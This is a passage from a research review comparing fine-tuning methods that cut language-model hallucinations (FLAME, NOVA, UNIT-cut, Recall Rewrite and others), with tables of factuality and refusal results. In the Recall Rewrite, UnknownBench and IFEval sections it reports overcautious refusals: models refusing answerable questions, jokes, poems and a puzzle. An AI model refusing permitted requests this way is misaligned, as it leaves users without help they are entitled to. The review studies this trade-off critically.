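The first table shows the effect of SFT alone. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons won against the model trained on human answers. The other columns come from biographies of 183 people, and claim counts are averages per biography.

| Model | Win rate | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with examples in the prompt | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
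| SFT on human answers | 50.0% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT on self-written answers only | 48.1% | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| SFT with FLAME's mixture | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

With FLAME's mixture, the model made about seven fewer false claims per biography and one fewer true claim. But on FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts, it scored 54.2, compared with 54.4 for training on human answers, so the data step alone did not help on every test.

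The next table adds preference training. Here the win rates are against the standard pipeline in the first row.

| SFT data | Preference pairs | Win rate | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ordinary | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Human | Ordinary and factual | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME's mixture | Ordinary | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME's mixture | Ordinary and factual | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

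The full method scored 5.6 points higher than the standard pipeline. Its biographies contained an average of 6.5 fewer false claims and slightly more true ones, so the gain did not come from leaving out true claims. Changing the SFT data accounts for 4.0 points on its own, and adding the factual pairs accounts for 2.6. On FAVA, the full method raised the score from 52.9 to 58.9.

The 51.2% win rate means the two models were about equally helpful. With 805 prompts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

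Ordinary preference training made both SFT models less accurate, because it rewarded longer and more detailed answers. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B shows the same trade-off more strongly, winning 66.2% of comparisons against the standard pipeline but making 43.6 false claims per biography. Even the model trained with the full method made more false claims than true ones and scored below the base model. However, the base model had example biographies in its prompt and wrote much shorter biographies.

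Sorting the prompts mattered. When Lin and colleagues skipped this step and mixed human and self-written answers for every prompt, the SFT model's win rate fell from 51.2% to 47.6% and its FActScore from 49.5 to 48.4. In another test, they started from the model trained on human answers and made factual pairs for all prompts in the preference stage. This raised FActScore from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Fact-checking fictional stories does little to help a model and may make the stories worse.

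The researchers tried scoring only the factual sentences in each answer, leaving out text that needs no checking, such as the "Of course" that might open an answer about the Commodore. FActScore fell to 42.9, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences were factual. Ways of building more factual pairs from the same answers made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Why a smaller model did not improve

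In 2026, Becker and colleagues applied FLAME's data step to Qwen 3 4B and found no gain over training on human answers. They left out FLAME's preference stage, but that can't explain why their result differed from FLAME's, since the data step alone had helped Llama 2 70B on biographies.

Training a small model on its own answers brought no gain in the pilot study, probably because a small model's answers contain many more errors than a large model's. Before any fine-tuning, biographies written by Llama 2 scored 53.1 for the version with 70 billion parameters and 39.1 for the version with 7 billion.

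The number of samples may matter too. Lin and colleagues used ten answers per factual prompt, while Becker and colleagues describe replacing each human answer with one sampled answer and training on it for five epochs. If that answer gives the wrong release year for the Commodore, the model is trained on the wrong year five times and never on the other answers it might have written. Using ten answers would come closer to the average over the model's possible answers, where the training updates cancel out. The replication also used a different classifier, a different search model and a learning rate ten times higher. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

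*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a broader test on three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on reference texts, mostly from Wikipedia, or on texts it had written itself. They filtered the self-written texts by keeping either claims that the reference text supported (external filtering) or claims that a probe of the model's activations classified as true (internal filtering). They held the number of claims per training text constant. The table gives the percentage of supported claims in the models' answers about new subjects, averaged over the three models.

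| Training text | Biographies | Plot summaries | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 41.3 | 27.2 | 49.9 |
| Self-written, claims chosen at random | 46.3 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
| Self-written, checked against the reference | 62.6 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Self-written, checked by the probe | 68.2 | 60.8 | 64.9 |

Unfiltered self-written text did better than the reference text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject, and worse in three. These mixed results make it less surprising that FLAME's data step helped one model and not another. With either filter, self-written text did better than the reference text in all nine combinations, so most of the benefit came from removing claims the model had made up.

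The probe did at least as well as the external check in every case, although it left more false claims in the training data. This supports matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge instead of to the truth. But the probe's training labels came from reference texts about other subjects, so it still relied on some outside facts. Refusal rates also varied widely, so part of the difference in results may come from which subjects the models described. Mistral, for example, refused 66.5% of requests for plot summaries after training on random self-written claims, compared with 29.5% after training on reference texts.

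### What developers report doing

Meta describes a related method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its stated principle is that post-training, which means all the training after pretraining, should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Llama 3 does most of the work:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
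4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have it write a refusal to use as the demonstration.

Suppose a passage states that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District. If Llama 3 keeps answering "Belmopan" when asked for the district's capital, the new demonstration is a refusal to answer. The check for informativeness identifies the confident errors, since an answer that makes no specific claim does not need correcting.

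FLAME trains on whatever the model writes, while this method compares the model's answers with a source and replaces its consistent errors with refusals. The source is text the model has already seen, so the developers don't need a separate set of trivia questions. However, large models store many facts that they fail to recall, so some refusals will be about facts the model has stored.

The pretraining text can be wrong. If it contains the blood type myth, a model that repeats the myth would pass the test. Meta therefore also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Meta does not report in its factuality section how much either step helped.

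Refusals may also be a poor remedy for false beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. After training on refusals for 1,000 errors that didn't draw on such knowledge, a LLaMA model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its errors did draw on it. Training directly on errors that drew on such knowledge raised the 28% only to 33%, because the model's internal states for these errors varied too much between subjects for it to learn a general rule. Training a model to refuse a question about Toledo District might therefore not teach it to refuse when it confuses another capital with a better-known city.

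A model can also refuse too many questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the largest Llama 3.1 chat model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable ones. Other parts of its training may have contributed to these refusals.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that protects better against this. Without it, the model almost never admitted ignorance and would invent a name if asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. The developers ran the model several times on trivia questions, including ones from TriviaQA. For SFT, they paired questions the model usually got right with correct answers written by GPT-4o, and questions it usually got wrong with refusals. They also added altered questions that have no answer, all paired with refusals.

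They then trained the model on preference pairs, ranking its correct answers above a refusal and a refusal above its wrong answers. A question the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes wrongly therefore produces both kinds of pair, which together rank the correct answer first, the refusal second and the wrong answer last. SFT alone can give such a question only one label.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning data limited to science, technology, engineering, mathematics, code and safety. Demonstrations on those subjects probably contain few obscure names and dates, although the report does not present its choice of subjects as a way to prevent hallucination. It still lists plausible but inaccurate statements among the model's limitations.

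## Removing unknown claims from demonstrations

A developer can also keep the human-written answers and delete only the claims that are unknown to the base model. When an answer states a single fact, as with "Where is Benedict located?", deleting the claim means deleting the whole example. Ordinary demonstrations contain many claims, and Becker and colleagues counted an average of 18.5 per answer in the OpenAssistant data. They classed about 13% of these claims as unknown to Qwen 3 4B, but rejecting every answer that contained one would discard two thirds of the answers.

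### Selecting whole examples by familiarity

Instead of rejecting every imperfect example, a developer can rank the examples and keep the most familiar ones. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, do this with a method called NOVA. The base model answers each prompt several times, and NOVA computes two scores from its answers:

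- **Spread.** The model's internal state at the end of each answer gives a vector. If the vectors lie close together, the model gives similar answers each time and probably knows the subject.
- **Match.** A separate model groups the answers that mean the same thing, then finds the group that the demonstration's answer belongs to. If that group contains six of ten answers, the match is 0.6. If the demonstration's answer fits none of the groups, the match is 0.

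The familiarity of an example is

$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{\text{match}}{\text{spread}}, \qquad \text{spread} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma + \text{constant}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The ratio makes sense only while the spread is positive, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

In early tests, choosing examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions. Si and colleagues therefore trained a second model to rate quality, using 3,751 examples labelled by experts, and ordered the examples by the average of their familiarity and quality ranks. The table shows FActScores on biographies after training on part of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. The rival methods also select examples, but not based on what the model knows.

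| Share of Alpaca used | NOVA | Best of three rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.3 | 48.2 |
| 10% | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| 15% | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| 100% | 42.4 | 42.4 |

Every model answered every prompt, so refusals did not affect these scores. With 5% of the data, NOVA gained 7.9 points over training on the full dataset, and the best competing method gained 5.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a small, well-chosen set, and selecting for familiarity added one or two points at most.

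The match score also seems poorly suited to long answers. Two answers count as equivalent only if each implies the other, and two long descriptions of the Commodore 64 will rarely contain exactly the same details. Even when an example scores well, the model trains on any unfamiliar claim in it.

### Cutting improbable claims

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes UNIT-cut, a method that splits each answer into claims, measures how uncertain the base model is about each one, and removes the uncertain claims. GPT-4o then writes a new answer from the claims that remain. If none remain, the new answer is an apology.

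The uncertainty score, called claim-conditioned probability, compares each token in a claim with the other tokens the model considers likely at that point. A second model judges whether each alternative keeps the meaning, contradicts it or changes the subject. Then

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{probability of tokens that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of tokens that keep or contradict it}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_{x \in \text{claim}} r(x)$$

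Suppose a model writes the invented claim "The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931", and after "opened in" it gave "1931" a probability of 30%, "1934" 20% and "the" 40%. The score excludes "the" because it could begin "the spring", which doesn't conflict with 1931. For the token "1931", *r* is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If *r* is 1 for every other token, the claim's uncertainty is 0.4.

UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset, so the cut-off varies between datasets. Wu and colleagues used two datasets, and kept a claim if the product of its *r* values was above about 0.002 in one and about 0.04 in the other. The method would remove a quarter of the claims whether the model had learned all of them or none.

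The researchers fine-tuned two models for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of 14,016 long answers to questions in fields such as medicine and finance. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of a baseline model, ignoring correctness. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, with ties counting as half a win.

| Model and test | True claims, original data | True claims, UNIT-cut | Informativeness, original data | Informativeness, UNIT-cut |
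|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildHalu | 73.8% | 88.9% | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, WildHalu | 80.6% | 83.1% | 39.9 | 45.2 |

They repeated the comparison with different amounts of data, and with and without a second set of demonstrations. UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. It made Llama's answers less informative every time, but Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16 cases. The gains in truthfulness came after only three epochs of training, which suggests that stopping early is not enough to prevent harm in long answers.

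The experiment has no control in which GPT-4o rewrites the answers after removing a random quarter of the claims. Some of the gain could therefore come from training on shorter, plainer text. The score also depends on a claim's position. Once Hubbard County has appeared in a demonstration, the model will assign a high probability to a second mention of it, even if it never learned a link between the county and Benedict.

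A variant called UNIT-ref keeps the original answer and adds a list of its uncertain claims, so the model learns to flag these claims instead of omitting them. This preserves coverage, but the flags were poor at identifying errors, with a balanced accuracy of about 49% to 55% (chance is 50%). Even with the best possible cut-off for the uncertainty score, balanced accuracy rarely passed 65%, so the score is only a rough guide to whether a claim is true.

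### Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues ask the base model about each claim directly. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5 mini for every step except answering the questions:

1. List the claims that the model would need to know to write the answer. These include knowledge that the answer never states, such as the three-line form of a haiku.
2. Keep the claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt. These made up 38% of the total.
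3. For each remaining claim, write five questions that make sense on their own and don't give away the answer.
4. Have the base model answer each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
5. Mark each answer as entailing the claim (stating all of it), contradicting it or unrelated.
6. Class the claim as known if at least two questions have an entailing answer and no more than two have a contradicting one.
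7. Remove the unknown claims with the smallest possible edits, or replace the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left.

Suppose the ten answers about the Corvale Bridge's opening in 1931 come out as follows:

| Question | Entailing answers | Contradicting answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

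Questions 1, 2 and 4 each have an answer that entails the claim, and questions 2 and 3 each have one that contradicts it. The claim meets both conditions and counts as known, although only four of the ten answers state it. If one of the answers to question 5 had given 1934, three questions would have a contradicting answer and the claim would count as unknown.

The rule requires two entailing questions in case one hints at the answer, and allows two contradicting ones in case a question is vague and has several correct answers. Like other tests that sample answers, it misses facts that the model stores but fails to recall.

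For Qwen 3 4B, 79.4% of the claims that needed stored knowledge passed. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 of the 3,467 answers became refusals. In one demonstration, the original answer was that a woodchuck would chuck a pound of wood a day because it eats a pound of plants. That figure wasn't in the model's stored knowledge, so in the rewritten answer the animal eats, and would chuck, "a modest amount".

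The method does not check whether claims are true. It removed the correct figure for dark matter, which the model consistently got wrong, and it would keep an annotator's false claim if the model gave the same wrong answer.

The filter also makes mistakes. One demonstration said that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Seven of the ten answers entailed this claim, but each question asked for both the city and the year, and the model named a wrong city in the other three answers, so the claim was removed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved there from Kraków in 1596, was kept with four entailing answers because none contradicted it. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers. The model may have known some of these but phrased its answers too loosely for the grader.

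Some errors came from the rewriting step. In seven cases, GPT-5 mini wrote a refusal even though no claims had been removed, including one for a simple logic puzzle about pizza. In 114 of the 302 refusals, it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge. More than half of those 114 answers contained code.

### Evidence Rewrite

Becker and colleagues also tested Evidence Rewrite, which starts from the base model's own text, as FLAME does. The model answers each factual prompt and then writes a version twice as long. GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims, checks each against five Wikipedia passages and writes a new answer from the supported claims. Prompts that need no facts keep their human answers.

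The method keeps only claims that the model wrote and that outside sources support, so it should remove both invented facts and false beliefs. Like other self-written answers, the new answers may omit facts the model knew, though starting from a longer version reduces these omissions.

### The comparison on Qwen 3 4B

The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the OpenAssistant data with the same settings, then tested it on 500 WildHalu entries and 500 biographies. The percentages exclude refusals.

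| Training data | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: supported claims | Biographies: supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

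Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but it lost about a quarter of the supported claims on WildHalu and half of them on biographies. UNIT-cut improved accuracy with almost no loss of coverage. Based on the percentages, it reduced unsupported claims in biographies from about 9,000 to 6,100, while the number of supported claims barely changed.

The value of Recall Rewrite's greater caution depends on the subject. Compared with UNIT-cut, it avoided about 4,100 unsupported claims on biographies and lost about 2,500 supported ones. On WildHalu, it avoided only about 720 unsupported claims and lost about 1,950 supported ones. A user would prefer it for WildHalu only if one unsupported claim did more harm than 2.7 supported claims did good. For biographies, the threshold is 0.6 supported claims.

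On WildHalu prompts that both models answered, the model trained on Recall Rewrite averaged 13.8 true and 2.6 false claims, compared with 17.1 and 4.5 for the model trained on human answers. It described the Brandenburg Gate without any of the earlier errors. It correctly described Monocle3 as software for analysing RNA from single cells, which the other model had called a brain implant. But it still guessed at times. It said that Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, has wings, and made 15 false claims about it, compared with four from the other model.

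Training the same base model on Tülu 3, a far larger set of demonstrations, did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 79.1% on WildHalu and 34.4% on biographies. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 85.9% on WildHalu and 60.5% on biographies, and refused to write 243 biographies, but its training differed in many other ways.

### How much of the gain comes from refusals

Refusals account for most of Recall Rewrite's gain in FActScore on biographies, because each one gets full marks. They supply 50.4 points of its 76.4 score, and a model that refused every request would score 100. Refusals also raise the share of supported claims, because the model then has easier people to describe.

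The refusals come largely from the 302 refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues reduced these to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. They used this setting to compare different rules for what counts as known:

| Rule | Claims classed as known | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.4% | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% |
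| One entailing question is enough | 83.2% | 34 | 3,854 | 43.0% |
| No limit on contradictions | 84.7% | 38 | 3,870 | 43.2% |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 40 | 2,802 | 49.3% |
| Three questions with both answers entailing | 53.6% | 65 | 3,198 | 49.8% |

With fewer refusals in training, the default rule had lower accuracy and coverage than UNIT-cut on biographies, though it was still slightly more accurate on WildHalu (82.8%). Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore depends on the refusals it adds. The two strictest rules were still more accurate than UNIT-cut (45.1%), but produced far fewer supported claims.

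### Varying the share of known claims

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of unknown claims, because the methods also change answer length, style and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore trained Qwen 3 4B on three datasets that used the same prompts and each had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The datasets differed only in which claims requiring stored knowledge were kept in the ordinary answers.

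| Known share of these claims | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu refused | Biographies: supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

This is the best evidence that unknown claims cause errors in long answers, and the effect is far from linear. Accuracy on biographies fell by 12.3 points when the share of known claims in the training answers went from all to half, but by only a further 0.4 when it went from half to none. On WildHalu, the model trained on half-known answers did slightly worse than the one trained only on unknown claims. Under the linear formula that Gekhman and colleagues fitted to short answers, the half-known model would score midway between the other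 two.

The difference may come from how the datasets mix known and unknown material. In a half-unknown set of short questions, half the examples contain nothing unfamiliar. Here, the half-known set mixed known and unknown claims within each answer, so hardly any answers contained only known claims. If a model learns to guess from any answer that includes something it doesn't know, the 50% and 0% sets should have similar effects. Nobody has tested this by putting the unknown claims into only half of the long answers.

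Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so differences in length could also hide a further decline. Unknown claims were rarer, so the answers in the 0% set were shorter, and the model trained on them wrote about 12 claims per WildHalu answer, while the other two wrote 16. In any case, three points from one model are too few to determine the shape of the relationship.

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model refused to write 214 biographies after training on known claims and only 13 after training on the half-known mixture. This fits the account by Kang and colleagues, in which a model falls back on the responses it saw in unfamiliar examples. In the known-claims set, only the refusals were paired with many unfamiliar facts. The other two sets also included confident answers full of unfamiliar facts, and the model seems to have learned to answer that way instead.

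### The effect of later training stages

Developers usually follow SFT with other training, which might remove the errors anyway. OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, allows a partial test because its developers released versions from after SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks where a program can check the answers. Becker and colleagues compared these versions with two models they trained from the same base model on OpenAssistant data.

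| Version | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: supported claims | Biographies: supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% | 6,939 | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| Official, after DPO | 76.6% | 7,566 | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| Official, after RL | 78.5% | 7,235 | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| SFT on human answers | 77.9% | 7,830 | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
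| SFT with Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 6,730 | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

On biographies, the later stages raised accuracy by 21 points and taught the model to refuse. The model wrote about fewer people but wrote more about each one, so the total number of supported claims rose slightly. Recall Rewrite improved accuracy but reduced coverage, and the official final version beat it on both measures.

On WildHalu, the later stages hardly changed accuracy, and Recall Rewrite did better than all three official versions. It seems to address some errors that the usual later training leaves. But the official versions used different demonstrations, and nobody has put a model trained with Recall Rewrite through DPO or RL to see whether the gains combine.

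### Refusing the right questions

UnknownBench tests refusals with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on false premises (FalseQA), ask about invented concepts (NEC) or replace nouns in real questions with made-up words (RefuNQ). The table shows the percentage of each kind that Qwen 3 4B refused to answer. The figures for answerable questions are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

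| Test | Human answers: unanswerable | Human answers: answerable | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable | Recall Rewrite: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57 | 12 | 64 | 23 |
| NEC | 44 | 12 | 66 | 27 |
| RefuNQ | 51 | 24 | 79 | 47 |

Recall Rewrite detected more of the unanswerable questions but roughly doubled wrongful refusals. The share of questions handled correctly fell by 1.8 points on FalseQA but rose by 3.8 on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ.

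The paper emphasises the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions refused with the share of refusals that were justified. Recall Rewrite scored 68.7 to 69.9, higher than the other methods on every test. But a model that refused everything would score 66.7 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, so these scores are weak evidence that the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

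Some refusals were plainly mistaken on WildHalu, too. Of the 55 subjects that the model refused to describe, the ordinary model was mostly wrong about 31 and mostly right about eight. One of the eight was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. The ordinary model had made 21 claims about it, all true.

### Effects on other abilities

Recall Rewrite had little effect on general ability. It averaged 68.9 on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for training on human answers. Its score fell by 3.2 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format. It refused 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and opinions that need few or no facts. On prompts without a refusal, the two models did equally well. The training data contained similar mistakes, including a refusal to tell a joke,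 so a simple check on the rewriter might recover the loss.

The score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by 2.3 points without any refusals. The ordinary model solved 102 problems that the Recall Rewrite model missed, and the reverse was true of 71. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to variation between training runs, which is plausible but would take repeated runs to confirm.

### Cost and scope

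The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $43.98 for 3,468 demonstrations, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, a million demonstrations would cost about $12,700, and the base model would also have to answer more than 100 million questions. Becker and colleagues therefore present Recall Rewrite more as a precise research tool than as a method ready for large datasets. The claims and questions account for about two thirds of the cost and do not depend on the base model, so a developer switching to another model could reuse them and repeat only the answering, grading and rewriting.

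The experiments used small models and the first turns of English conversations. Both factual tests require a description of one named thing, and language models checked the descriptions. A single model, GPT-5 mini, chose the claims, wrote the questions, graded the answers and rewrote the text, so its tendencies could affect every stage. The results may not hold for long answers that combine many facts with reasoning, for which the researchers say good questions are harder to write.
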